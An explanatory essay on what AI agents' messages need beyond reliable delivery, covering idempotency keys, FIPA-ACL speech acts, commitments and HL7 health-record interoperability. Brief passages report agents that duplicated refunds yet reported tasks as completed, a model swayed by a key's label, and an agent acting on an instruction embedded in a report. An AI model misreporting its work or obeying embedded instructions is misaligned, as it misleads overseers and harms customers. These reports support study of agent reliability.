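# Why AI agents need more from each other's messages than reliable delivery

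## What delivery guarantees cover and what they leave out

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking in information, choosing a next step and carrying it out, often through tools such as a database or a payment service. Most agents now run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Agents send each other messages to divide work, so one may search for flights while another books them. A communication protocol is the set of rules for the form and order of those messages and for what each side does when something fails. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 protocols for agents, including A2A, which connects agents to one another, and MCP, which connects them to tools. Most had good support for transporting and formatting messages but little for checking that both sides understood a message the same way.

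### Making a request take effect once

A delivery guarantee is a promise about whether, how often and in what order messages arrive. Because networks lose messages, a sending program can either send each message once and accept some losses, which is called at-most-once delivery, or resend it until an acknowledgement comes back, which is called at-least-once delivery. At-least-once delivery produces duplicates because acknowledgements can get lost too. OASIS, the standards body behind MQTT, a messaging protocol for small devices, gives sensor readings as a case for at-most-once delivery because another reading will soon follow a lost one. Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Overview of Messaging Systems and Their Applicability to Agentic AI* that Kafka, a system for large streams of messages, delivers at least once by default, which can leave agents to discard the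 duplicates themselves.

Repeats do harm when the message asks for an action. Suppose a customer paid $100 for an order and one item, worth $30, arrived broken. The shop's agent asks a payment service to refund $30, and no reply comes within the time limit. The request may have failed, it may still be running, or the refund may have gone through and only the reply got lost. If the agent asks again and the first request did succeed, the customer gets $60. (A refund of the whole $100 would be safer to repeat, since the service would have nothing left to return.)

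The usual remedy is to make the request idempotent, meaning that carrying it out several times has the same result as carrying it out once. Some operations have this property already, such as setting a delivery address. "Refund $30" does not, so the sender attaches a unique identifier, an idempotency key, and uses the same key for every retry. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, set out what the service should do with it:

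- If the key is new, the service processes the request.
- If the key belongs to a finished request, the service returns the earlier result and does nothing more.
- If the first request is still running, the service replies with an error.
- If the key comes back with different contents, say a refund of $40, the service rejects the request.

Their draft expired in April 2026 without becoming an internet standard, but payment companies had adopted the method long before. PayPal documents a problem almost the same as the refund one. A request to collect a payment times out although the payment succeeded, and a retry with the same identifier returns the completed payment without collecting it again. This protection can lapse. According to *Idempotent requests*, Stripe can delete an identifier once it is 24 hours old, and a retry after the deletion counts as a new request.

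Several groups have measured this problem in AI agents. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 trials with simulated services that failed in controlled ways. When only the reply was lost, the strongest models almost always checked what had happened before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of trials. When the first request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of trials.

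Li also proved that checking alone cannot solve this problem unless the agent knows how long a request can remain in progress. Without that knowledge, an agent cannot tell a failed request from a slow one, so if it retries failed requests, it will also retry slow ones. Keys do solve the problem. When Li let every action accept a key, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of trials. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it for the retry. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

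Whether a model chooses the right key depends partly on wording. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) showed models the valid key alongside an invalid one. When the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 trials. When the prompt called it an "Alternative key string", Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40. The mechanism for removing duplicates worked perfectly throughout the tests, so the failures came from how Luna read the label. Two related models, Sol and Terra, reused the valid key every time, and the tests covered only four invented software tasks.

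Systems add other guarantees to these. Ordering means that messages arrive in the sequence they were sent. Integrity checks reveal whether the content changed on the way. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading it. Sender authentication, often through a digital signature, establishes which agent sent a message.

### Why meaning stayed outside the network

These guarantees all deliberately leave out what a message means. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) defined the engineer's problem as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. Shannon acknowledged that messages often have meaning but called it "irrelevant to the engineering problem", because a telephone or telegraph system has to work for every message a person might choose to send.

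A year later, the mathematician Warren Weaver put this into a wider scheme in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), which separated three levels of problem. Level A is technical and concerns how accurately the symbols arrive. Level B is semantic and concerns how precisely they convey the intended meaning. Level C concerns whether that meaning leads the receiver to act as the sender wished. Weaver compared an engineering theory of communication to a discreet telegraph clerk who accepts every telegram and pays no attention to what it says. In his view, any limit on accuracy at Level A also limits what is possible at B and C. He also proposed the term "semantic noise" for distortions of meaning that the source did not intend.

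Shannon's argument explains why a network can ignore meaning. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) later explained why a network can't perform some checks even when its designers want it to. Its example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk may return bad data, the software may make a copying error, the memory may fail, the network may damage a packet, or either computer may crash halfway. A perfect network would prevent only the packet damage. To be sure the copy is correct, the receiving program has to read the finished file back from its own disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and compare it with the original's. Once it does that, a more reliable network makes the transfer faster but doesn't make the final copy any more likely to be correct.

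A network at M.I.T. checked every packet on each hop between machines, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But the checks did not cover data while a machine was copying it internally, and one machine along the route swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. These errors corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printed listings by hand.

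The same reasoning covers receipts and duplicates. ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a receipt for every message it delivered, but these receipts were of little use to applications. They needed confirmation that the receiving program had acted on the message, which only that program could give. A network can suppress duplicates it creates, but if a program itself sends a refund request twice, the network carries two different messages. Only the programs at the ends can recognize them as one request, so the sender has to supply the idempotency key and the payment service has to enforce it.

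Saltzer and colleagues called their end-to-end argument a guideline, not an absolute rule. Checks inside the network can save many retries, and identifying the ends takes some care. In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors later noted that firewalls and caches, which act on traffic between the ends, had challenged the argument, and held that designers should consider trust when deciding where to place a function.

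The end-to-end argument does not really justify leaving meaning out of a protocol for agents, even if only the agents can judge it. Two computers can compare checksums only if one sends its value to the other. Similarly, a receiving agent needs information to judge a claim by, and much of that information has to travel with the message. Yuan and colleagues describe how, when a protocol leaves meaning out, developers handle it in prompts and custom code, which creates hidden problems when systems have to work together.

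### Same format, different meaning

Two systems have syntactic interoperability when each can parse the other's messages, and semantic interoperability when they also interpret those messages the same way. "Book a flight to Springfield", an example from Yuan and colleagues, can pass every format check and still leave the receiver to pick between Illinois and Massachusetts, whereas a human travel agent would ask which one the customer meant.

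*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol layer in which agents first agree on a schema, a formal list of the details a task requires, and then ask about anything the schema shows to be missing or ambiguous. On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, the model Claude Sonnet answered 35% correctly when it had to guess and 52% with the new layer. On flight requests with a missing detail, accuracy rose from 0% to 72%.

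The schema explains only part of the improvement. When the model could ask a question in ordinary language, it reached 44% and 67%, and on the flight requests the new layer did just as well after the researchers hid the list of possible values. The simulated partner also answered every question correctly, which real partners will not always do. The result is stronger evidence for giving agents a way to ask questions than for any particular schema.

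### Four things a delivered message can lack

An agent can only ask about missing information if it notices that something is missing. Suppose a logistics agent sends the purchasing agent of a bicycle factory the message "Supplier B can deliver 400 units by Friday." The message arrives once, intact and correctly signed. It is based on an email from Supplier B's sales desk, which had been asked about stock and replied that it could probably supply 400 brakes by Friday. The desk put the chance at 70% because a shipment of its own was running late.

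If the purchasing agent had all of this information, it would keep its backup supplier and check again on Wednesday. Each missing piece would lead it to make a different mistake.

**Intent** is what the sender wants the message to do, such as report, ask, offer or instruct. The logistics agent was reporting an answer, but nothing in the message shows that, so the purchasing agent takes it as an instruction and orders 400 brakes that no manager has approved. Early agent languages marked intent with labels called performatives. A signature is no substitute, because it identifies the sender but doesn't show whether that agent had the authority to order a purchase.

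**Confidence** is how likely someone thinks a claim is to be true, along with who that person or agent is and what they base it on. Suppose the purchasing agent knows that it is reading a report, but the 70% was lost along the way. The agent takes "can deliver" as certain and schedules a Saturday shift to fit the brakes. Three times in ten, the workers will come in and find nothing to fit. A number alone would not be enough to prevent this, because the logistics agent might be 99% sure that it copied the email correctly, and a receiver could easily mistake that figure for the chance of a delivery.

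**Context** covers the definitions, units, time, place and earlier exchanges that a reader needs to understand a message as the sender meant it. For example, Supplier B counts single brakes, while the factory counts pairs. The message doesn't specify which, so the purchasing agent promises a shop 400 bicycles and gets brakes for 200. This is a clear example of Weaver's semantic noise, and no format check would have caught it because both systems parsed the number 400 without error.

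**Origin** is the person, agent, tool or document that first produced a claim. It may differ from the sender, which is the agent that transmitted the message. Here the sender is the logistics agent and the origin is the sales desk. Suppose the factory's inventory agent has read the same email and passes on the same claim, with the same 70%. The purchasing agent now has two messages from two senders, each with a valid signature. Without knowing the origin, it counts them as independent confirmations, although both come from one email. It decides that the delivery is now very likely and cancels the backup supplier.

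Both signatures in that last case are genuine, but they prove only which agent sent each message and don't identify the sales desk as the source. If the logistics agent had counted the brakes in a warehouse itself, it would have been both sender and source, and its signature would have covered both. A single relay is enough to separate the two. The end-to-end argument applies here too, if the ends are taken to be Supplier B's sales desk and the purchasing agent. Only Supplier B can confirm whether the brakes will be ready, and the purchasing agent can't ask its sales desk unless the message names the desk as the source.

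## KQML and FIPA-ACL, the early languages that stated intent

Long before language models, researchers built two agent languages in which every message stated the sender's intent. KQML appeared in the early 1990s and FIPA-ACL a few years later. Both drew on the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle's speech act theory, which treats speaking as action. A registrar who declares a couple married changes their legal status by saying so. Everyday remarks are also actions. "I'll be there at six" may be a prediction, a promise or a threat, and the words alone don't show which.

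In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh explains the terms of speech act theory with the example of a person who wants a window opened. The locution is the wording, which might be a direct question or a hint. The illocution is the purpose of the words, here a request. The perlocution is the effect on the listener, who may or may not open the window.

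In 1979, Cohen and Perrault put this into a form that programs could use. As Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) explain in their lecture slides, they treated each speech act as a step in a plan, with preconditions and an effect. Before requesting something, a speaker must want it, believe that the hearer can do it, and believe that the hearer thinks so too. The request only makes the hearer aware of what the speaker wants, because a speaker generally cannot force a hearer to agree.

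### From speech acts to message fields

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a project that ARPA, the US military's research agency, funded to let programs share knowledge. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) describes a message that opens with a performative, the label that names the speech act. The software that handles KQML messages ignores the content, apart from finding where it begins and ends, so the label has to indicate how the receiver should treat the content. In one example, a sender queries a server about the price of IBM shares. If the sender uses the label `ask-one`, the server returns a single answer. With `ask-all` it returns every answer as a set, and with `subscribe` it keeps sending replies as the price changes.

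FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, set out to write a formal standard. It grew out of a meeting in London in April 1996, according to FIPA (1997), and by 2002 it had 56 members, all of them companies or universities. In December of that year FIPA (2002) published the standard version of its library of 22 "communicative acts", its term for performatives. In the resulting language, FIPA-ACL (for "agent communication language"), the logistics agent's message about the brakes could look like this:

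```
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name logistics)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name purchasing))
  :content "can_deliver(supplier_b, 400, friday)"
  :language Prolog
  :ontology bicycle-parts
  :in-reply-to stock-question-12)
```

- `inform` is the performative, and it marks the message as a report. If the logistics agent had wanted the purchasing agent to place an order, it would have used `request` and put an action in the content.
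- `:sender` and `:receiver` name the two agents. The receiver is a set because one message can go to several agents.
- `:language` names the formal language of the content, here the logic programming language Prolog, so that the receiver can parse it.
- `:ontology` names the shared vocabulary that defines the terms in the content. It could specify, for instance, whether 400 counts single brakes or pairs.
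- `:in-reply-to` repeats an identifier that the purchasing agent put in the `reply-with` field of its question, so it can match the answer to the question.

In a companion standard on message structure, FIPA (2002) defined 13 fields and made only the performative mandatory. The purchasing agent would have known from that field that it was reading a report, so it would have had no reason to order 400 brakes without approval. But none of the 13 fields records where a claim came from or how confident anyone is in it. Developers could add their own fields with names beginning "X-", but other agents didn't have to interpret them.

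FIPA's `propagate` act even removes the original sender's name. An agent uses it to send a message along a chain of other agents. Each agent that forwards the message puts its own name in the sender field of both the outer message and the message inside. After two hops, the receiver sees only the name of the last relay.

### What a sender had to believe before informing

FIPA did not rely on the ordinary meaning of the word "inform". It defined the act in a logic of beliefs:

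```
inform(i, j, φ)
  Precondition:  Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
  Effect sought: Bⱼφ
```

Here i is the sender, j is the receiver and φ (phi) is the claim. The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". The other symbols describe states of mind:

- Bᵢφ means that the sender believes the claim.
- Bifⱼφ means that the receiver has made up its mind, and believes either that the claim is true or that it is false.
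- Uifⱼφ means that the receiver is unsure but leans one way, and thinks the claim more likely true than false or the reverse.

The precondition is therefore that the logistics agent believes Supplier B can deliver 400 brakes by Friday, and does not believe that the purchasing agent already has a view on the question. It doesn't have to find out whether the purchasing agent has one. The intended effect is that the purchasing agent comes to believe the claim too. FIPA did not promise this effect, which depends on how far the receiver trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability.

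Other acts cover the cases that the second part rules out. If the logistics agent thinks that the purchasing agent is unsure but leans towards believing the delivery is possible, it should use `confirm`. If it thinks that the purchasing agent wrongly believes the delivery is impossible, it should use `disconfirm`. People often repeat an agreed price at the end of a negotiation to check that they understood each other, but a FIPA agent cannot use `inform` to do this if it knows that its partner already believes the price.

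The first part of the precondition matters more for the brakes. The sales desk put the chance at 70%, so an agent that accepts this figure thinks the delivery likely but is not sure of it. In FIPA's logic an agent cannot both believe a claim and be uncertain about it, which means that the logistics agent may not send this `inform` at all. It could send a different one, with the content that Supplier B's sales desk put the chance at 70%, because it does believe that. The purchasing agent would then have both the origin and the confidence. FIPA's definition of `inform`, if agents followed it, would have done much of the work that its message fields did not. (FIPA set no figure at which a strong leaning becomes a belief, so an agent at 95% would have to decide for itself.)

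### Beliefs that no outsider can check

The main objection is that nobody can tell whether an agent follows this definition. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) describes the test a standard would need, which is to determine whether a given program respects the language's meaning whenever it communicates. For `inform`, a tester would have to show that the program believes what it sends. Suppose the logistics agent is a short script that turns every supplier email into an `inform`. One engineer could argue that the script believes the emails because it acts on them, and another that it believes nothing because it only copies text. Wooldridge argues that there is no accepted method for settling such disagreements. FIPA acknowledged in the standard itself that it had not solved how to test conformance.

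Singh adds that even complete knowledge of how an agent works would not be enough to determine exactly what it believes. The problem is worse in open markets, where companies have little reason to show each other their code. If the brakes don't arrive, the factory cannot prove that the logistics agent broke the rules of the language, because the agent's owner can always reply that the agent sincerely believed the claim.

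FIPA's designers tried not to require any particular agent design, so their standard allows an agent's goals and intentions to exist only implicitly, in how a programmer wrote its code. This made the language easier to adopt but left testers with even less to examine.

Wooldridge proposed replacing belief with a kind of knowledge that a tester can work out from a program's code. A program knows a claim if the claim holds in every state of the whole system that the program cannot distinguish from the present one. For example, if a stock counter can read 400 only when 400 brakes are on the shelf, a program that reads 400 knows that they are there. Checking this requires the code of every program involved. Knowledge in this sense can never be false, so it rules out many useful messages. The logistics agent could not inform anyone about Friday's delivery, because its memory would be the same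 whether or not Supplier B's shipment was going to arrive on time. Wooldridge offered the language as a proof of concept, not as a serious candidate for a standard. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) later defined speech acts within a single agent programming language, which gives beliefs a clear meaning only for agents written in it.

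### Meaning as a public commitment

Singh responded by defining a message by what it publicly commits the sender to. In an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid whatever the bidder privately intended, and a click on "submit" in an online shop authorizes a payment. Singh writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), which means that the debtor x is committed to the creditor y, under the rules of the group G, that p is or will be true.

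Suppose, for example, that Supplier B and the bicycle factory both belong to an online marketplace. On Monday, Supplier B's agent sends the factory's purchasing agent a promise to deliver 400 single brakes by Friday. The message creates a commitment with Supplier B's agent as the debtor, the purchasing agent as the creditor and the marketplace as the group. Any private doubts Supplier B has do not affect the commitment. When the warehouse scans 400 brakes on Friday, the commitment is discharged. If the brakes had not arrived, Supplier B would have violated the commitment, and the marketplace's rules could have required it to pay compensation. These rules, which Singh calls metacommitments, can also govern whether a debtor may cancel. An observer can follow every step from the messages and the warehouse record, without looking inside either agent.

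Singh based this scheme on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of what speakers claim when they speak. An `inform` commits the sender to the claim being true, to believing it, and to having reason to know it. If the logistics agent sent "Supplier B can deliver 400 units by Friday" as its own claim, it would be accountable for whether the supplier could deliver. It would therefore have good reason to report only that the sales desk had told it so.

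Singh's version also covers authority, which FIPA's does not. FIPA requires the sender of a request to believe that the action is the receiver's to perform and that the receiver does not already intend to perform it, but the sender needs no right to ask. In Singh's version, the sender commits to the group that the receiver has already agreed to accept the sender's requests. If a logistics agent ordered brakes through the purchasing agent without such an agreement, it would break a commitment that others could check.

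The approach has limits. Singh concedes that agents in an open system cannot safely determine whether another agent is sincere, so the commitment to believe a claim remains as hard to check as FIPA's precondition. Commitments also need a lasting record, but *CoordX Types* (2026), a proposal for records that agents share, notes that messages in the older languages don't persist after they are sent. Even with a record, the check comes late, since the factory can show that Supplier B failed to deliver only after the workers have come in on Saturday. The receiver also knows only who is answerable for a claim, not how likely it is to be true.

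### Why companies did not adopt the languages

FIPA's members included Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Fujitsu, and several software toolkits adopted its standard, but it never won the commercial support its founders had hoped for. The Swiss organization dissolved in 2005. The IEEE, an engineering association, took over its work and accepted FIPA as its eleventh standards committee on June 8 of that year.

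Much of the effort went into the ontologies. An agent could use the `:ontology` field only if both sides already had the same formal vocabulary. A factory with 20 suppliers would need either one vocabulary that all 21 companies accepted or 20 separate translations, and someone would have to update the vocabulary or translations whenever a new part came out. In 1994, Finin and colleagues predicted that there would probably be many shared ontologies rather than one. Fleming and colleagues later criticized FIPA-ACL because its ontology field was only a label and gave agents no way to align different vocabularies. An agent that didn't recognize the ontology could reply `not-understood` and give the reason, which let agents detect a mismatch but didn't help them fix it. This was the only act that FIPA required every compliant agent to support.

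The performatives had a similar problem. KQML let communities add new ones by agreement, which produced so many dialects that agents from different research groups could not understand each other. FIPA's fixed definitions were meant to prevent this, but developers seldom used them. FIPA warned that controlling an agent directly through the formal meanings was "an extremely ambitious undertaking", and advised developers to follow set conversation patterns, such as a request followed by an agreement or a refusal. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* explains that JADE, a toolkit for building FIPA agents, did not explicitly take the formal meanings into account. The add-on had to supply even basic checks, such as rejecting an `inform` whose content was an action instead of a claim. In most FIPA systems, then, the performatives probably marked steps in a set conversation and had little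 to do with agents' beliefs.

In *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*, Labrou, Finin and Peng complained that arguments over formal meaning had crowded out practical problems that developers had to solve before they could build robust systems. Finin had himself helped to design KQML. According to *CoordX Types*, neither the 1994 KQML paper nor FIPA's message standard defined how a receiver could authenticate a message. Yuan and colleagues also say that languages of this kind fitted poorly with the web interfaces that companies were adopting.

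### Whether language models still need labels

A language model can read "Supplier B can deliver 400 units by Friday" without a formal content language or an ontology, which removes much of the work that held FIPA-ACL back. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) argues that natural language also lets agents express nuance and social cues that a formal language cannot encode. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) also objects to the message types, calling a small, fixed set inherently limited because each system may need speech acts of its own.

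Other reassessments favor bringing labels back. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of systems in which language models talk to each other, warns that a receiver may infer a goal the sender never had, which can cause deadlocks or spreading errors. It recommends standard performatives and a way for agents to confirm what a message means before taking high-impact actions. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts the structured messages of earlier research with the ad hoc natural language of current agents. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) suggests that developers could borrow from the 1990s protocols when writing prompts and interfaces.

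These are mostly arguments, with little evidence to test them. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) found that few studies had examined whether natural language suits communication between agents. Speech act categories are still useful for analysis. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used them to classify what language models wrote to each other while playing Among Us, a game in which some players hide their roles. Researchers can classify a message after the game has ended, but a purchasing agent has to know what a message is for before it acts.

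New proposals have some of the old problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends eight performatives adapted from FIPA's for use with language models. It defines `inform` by what the sender believes, so Singh and Wooldridge's objection still applies. It also changes the meaning of `confirm`. In FIPA's standard, an agent confirms a claim to a receiver that is unsure of it, while in the guide an agent confirms that something has happened, such as the completion of a task. Two agents could both use `confirm` and mean different things by it, as KQML's users did with their shared labels.

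*CBCL* (2026), a new formal language for agents, addresses the dialect problem by letting agents propose, query and adopt definitions through ordinary messages. An agent that installs a definition publicly commits to it, which extends Singh's idea of commitment to cover vocabulary. Installing a definition doesn't guarantee that a language model will use the terms correctly.

Language models seem to have replaced the ontologies more than the performatives. A model can often work out what a term means from context, and it can ask when it can't. Intent is harder to recover, because the same words can report a fact or imply an instruction. A label adds only one word to a message, and ordinary software can check it. The factory's ordering system could refuse any order that did not cite a message labeled `request` from an approved agent. If the purchasing agent then misread an `inform` as an instruction,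 the system would block the order.

A check like this has to run outside the language model. The model receives the label and the content together as text, and the tests of retry keys described earlier showed that the wording of a label can change what a model does. A message labeled `inform` can still contain the sentence "Order 400 brakes now", and the model may act on it.

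## Health records exchanged without shared meaning

Medicine built the shared vocabularies that the early agent languages never got. A hospital usually runs separate computer systems for its laboratory, pharmacy, wards and billing office, often from different companies, and they all need information about the same patients. Many of these systems exchange it in formats from Health Level Seven, or HL7, a standards organization that began work in 1987. HL7 has since tried four main approaches. Each new one fixed a weakness in an earlier one, but a message that passes every format check can still mislead its reader.

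### A glucose result without its unit

Before HL7 published version 2 of its standard at the end of the 1980s, a hospital with ten systems could need 45 custom connections, one for each pair. Version 2 gave the systems a common format, and by 2006 it was widely used in over 20 countries, according to HealthManagement (2006).

A version 2 message consists of lines called segments, and vertical bars divide each segment into fields. A laboratory could report a patient's blood glucose like this:

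```
OBX|1|NM|14749-6^Glucose^LN||5.5|mmol/L|3.9-5.5|N|||F
```

- `OBX` marks the segment as an observation, and `NM` means that the result is a number.
- `14749-6^Glucose^LN` identifies the test, with a code from a public list.
- `5.5` is the result and `mmol/L`, millimoles per liter, is the unit.
- `3.9-5.5` is the laboratory's normal range, and `N` marks the result as normal.
- `F` means that the result is final and not preliminary.

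The field after the `N`, empty here, can hold the probability that a result is true. Unlike FIPA-ACL, Version 2 therefore had a place for confidence, although the field mainly suits results that fall into categories.

Three code systems appear in all the later standards:

- LOINC identifies what someone measured or observed, such as glucose in blood plasma.
- SNOMED CT covers clinical concepts such as diseases, symptoms and procedures.
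- UCUM gives each unit of measurement a single code that software can read.

Version 2 doesn't require any of them. It also makes the unit optional, and many laboratories identify tests by their own local codes. The same result could therefore arrive like this:

```
OBX|1|NM|GLU^Glucose^L||5.5||||||F
```

The receiving system can parse this segment without an error, but the segment doesn't give a unit for the 5.5. British laboratories report glucose in millimoles per liter (mmol/L) and American ones in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). A millimole of glucose weighs about 180 milligrams, so 5.5 mmol/L is 990 milligrams per liter, or 99 mg/dL, which is normal. A doctor who read the number as 5.5 mg/dL would think the patient had one eighteenth of their actual glucose level, far below the level at which people lose consciousness.

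The first segment contains three clues, each enough to prevent this mistake. It states the unit, it gives a normal range that makes sense only in mmol/L, and it uses the LOINC code for glucose measured by number of molecules, which differs from the code for glucose measured by weight. The second segment has none of these clues.

Version 2 also lets hospitals define their own segments, with names that begin with Z. One hospital might use a segment called `ZPL` for a patient's preferred language, and another might use it for the patient's insurance plan. As with KQML's performatives, this produced dialects, and engineers had to negotiate the details of each new connection.

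### One model for every message

HL7 meant version 3 to end the dialects. In 1996 it decided to derive its messages from a single description of health care, the Reference Information Model. HL7's *RIM Maintenance and Tooling Documentation* quotes the resulting rule that every version 3 specification must be based on a set of common models.

The central class in this model is the Act, a record of something that someone has done, is doing, intends to do or has asked for. People, drugs and devices take part in an Act through roles, such as patient or nurse. Every Act has a "mood", which separates an event that took place from an order, a proposal or a promise. A glucose test in the event mood is a result, while the same test in the request mood is an order for the test. The mood works much like a performative, so version 3 required senders to state their intent.

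Version 3 also dealt with the missing unit. Quantities take their units from UCUM, and if a sender leaves the unit out, the standard treats the number as dimensionless, like a ratio. Software can then detect that a glucose concentration of 5.5 with no unit is an error, because glucose concentration is not dimensionless.

The model drew criticism from philosophy as well as from programmers. Smith and Ceusters (2006), in *HL7 RIM*, argued that it left unclear whether its classes described things in the world or records of those things. The class LivingSubject, for example, covered "a person, dog, microorganism or a plant", yet the model allowed a LivingSubject only two states, "normal" and "nullified". "Nullified" was for entries created in error, so it described a record rather than a living thing. Similarly, "stopping a medication" could mean that a patient stopped taking a drug or that the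 status of a record changed from active to aborted.

Smith and Ceusters thought this confusion would cause practical trouble when two systems exchanged messages about the same thing. Each hospital has its own record of a patient called John Smith. A social security number can link these records, but tumors and fractures hardly ever have identifiers. If two doctors each report an observation of a tumor, the receiver may have to work out from dates and other details whether they saw the same one.

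Mead Walker, a defender of version 3, asked why the distinction mattered. In an email that appears in HL7 Watch's *Is there a difference between a person and a door?* (2006), he pointed out that anyone can learn whether he has a mustache by looking at him or at his photograph. Smith, who ran the blog, answered with the example of blood pressure. A patient has a blood pressure all day, whether or not anyone measures it. A measurement happens at a particular moment, and the result depends on whether the patient was sitting or lying down, which instrument the nurse used and how large the cuff was. Someone who confuses the two can mistake a single reading for a lasting condition.

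Researchers also disagreed about how to record where a claim came from. The model tended to record facts as reports, such as "observation by physician of swelling". Earlier researchers had defended this style partly because doctors disagree. "A found a tumor" and "B found no tumor" can both be true, while "there is a tumor" and "there is no tumor" cannot. Smith and Ceusters objected that software cannot safely infer swelling from a report of it. They preferred to record the swelling directly and attach data on who entered it, when and from what source. Both designs preserve the source, but the second stores it separately from the claim, which makes the claim easier to use and also easier to pass on without its source.

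Gunther Schadow, who worked on the model, replied in *Schadow Response* that readers should put the words "information about" before the name of every class. He argued that the model included distinctions others had dismissed as too philosophical, such as whether one thing was a part of another, an ingredient of it or a member of it. He conceded that the definitions had minor flaws and offered to take specific change proposals to HL7. His reading removes many of the contradictions, but he called it an "implicit principle", so a programmer who had only the documentation could easily miss it.

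The defenders also took this position at a 2006 panel debate. According to the outline published by the University at Buffalo, they admitted that the documentation was imperfect but thought that the critics misunderstood the model's purpose. HL7 Watch (2007) reported that the model itself now existed in several dialects. The 2006 edition of the standard, for instance, contained a version based on one that members had last voted on in 2003.

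Grahame Grieve, a developer who had worked on the standards for years, made a more practical case in Health Intersections' *HL7 needs a fresh look because V3 has failed* (2011). He argued that Version 3's method imposed consistency on HL7's standards, but most of the inconsistency in health data came from outside HL7. The method also required people to model everything in advance, because later changes were too expensive. The resulting models were so large that only big programs with expert staff could implement them. He wrote that Version 3 had achieved "semantic interoperability but not clinical interoperability", and that people noticed the difference only when they tried to use it.

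Grieve then defended version 3 in *HL7 can have a fresh look because v3 succeeded* (2011). He argued that several countries had made it work for national health programs that needed more than version 2 could reasonably provide, and that it had shown a standard with fully modeled meanings was possible. In *v3 has failed?* (2011), he reported that readers had defended it on similar grounds and that some had added that the task was impossibly hard anyway. He had once agreed with them, but after designing an alternative he concluded that version 3 made a hard task harder. He gave his case against it "a slim points victory".

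### Documents that passed validation

Even Grieve counted one product of version 3, the Clinical Document Architecture (CDA), as a success. A CDA document contains both text for human readers and coded data for software, so a doctor can still read the text if the software can't use the codes. HL7 later combined several American guides to such documents into the Consolidated CDA (C-CDA), which covers discharge summaries, progress notes and other common types.

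The US government gave companies a strong reason to adopt the C-CDA document format. A 2009 law provided over $30 billion to encourage the use of electronic records, and the share of hospitals with them rose from under 10% to more than 80% in about five years, according to *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack*. In the second stage of the program, which began in 2014, record systems had to produce C-CDA documents to be certified.

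The new documents combined HL7's model with outside code systems, which sometimes gave senders two ways to express the same fact. Heymans, McKennirey and Phillips (2011), in *Semantic validation of the use of SNOMED CT in HL7 clinical documents*, warned of gaps in the guidance on using the two together. Suppose a patient's father had diabetes. One system can send the SNOMED CT code for a family history of diabetes, while another can send the code for diabetes and record in a separate field that the father had it. A receiver that reads only the second system's code will list diabetes as the patient's own disease.

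In *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?*, D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues (2014) examined how well the documents worked in practice. They contacted 107 organizations and collected 91 documents about fictional patients from 21 software products, 17 of which were certified by the end of the study. Two of the researchers then inspected one document from each product by hand for errors, which broke a mandatory rule, and variations, which broke no rule but could still confuse a receiver. They found 615 problems, counting each kind only once per section of a document.

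| Type of problem | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optional data left out or included | 161 | Only one product recorded a patient's position during a blood pressure reading |
| Wrong or missing codes | 142 | The code for penicillin appeared next to the word "codeine" |
| Irregular structure | 110 | A vaccine appeared among the test results |
| Incorrect data | 97 | A dose read "40 mg" where the drug code called for a number of tablets |
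| Inconsistent formats | 52 | One product expressed "every day" in hours and another in days |
| Poor links between text and data | 45 | The data gave a cough as an allergic reaction but did not link it to aspirin |

(Eight more problems did not fit any of these types.)

The penicillin example shows why a document with two versions of the same fact can be both safer and more confusing. A doctor who sees only the text will believe the patient takes codeine, while software that reads only the code will check for penicillin. A receiver that compares the two can detect the conflict, but it can't tell which version is right.

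D'Amore and colleagues also ran two automatic checks on the 21 documents. The first, a government validator used in certification, mainly tested structure, and ten documents passed it without an error. The second, a scorecard that one of the researchers had built, tested meaning, for instance whether codes existed and whether vital signs had UCUM units. Scores averaged 63% and ranged from 23% to 100%. The results of the two checks were not correlated, so a company could not expect a document with a clean structure to be clearer to the receiver.

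Several companies admitted that they had focused more on passing the validator than on what doctors needed. They also complained of ambiguous official guidance and too few examples to copy. The rules let products leave many fields empty. A medication needed a drug code, for example, but not the dose, the timing or the way to take it. If the timing was missing, the receiver could not tell whether the doctor had not known it, had written it only in the text, or had entered it in a product that never exported it.

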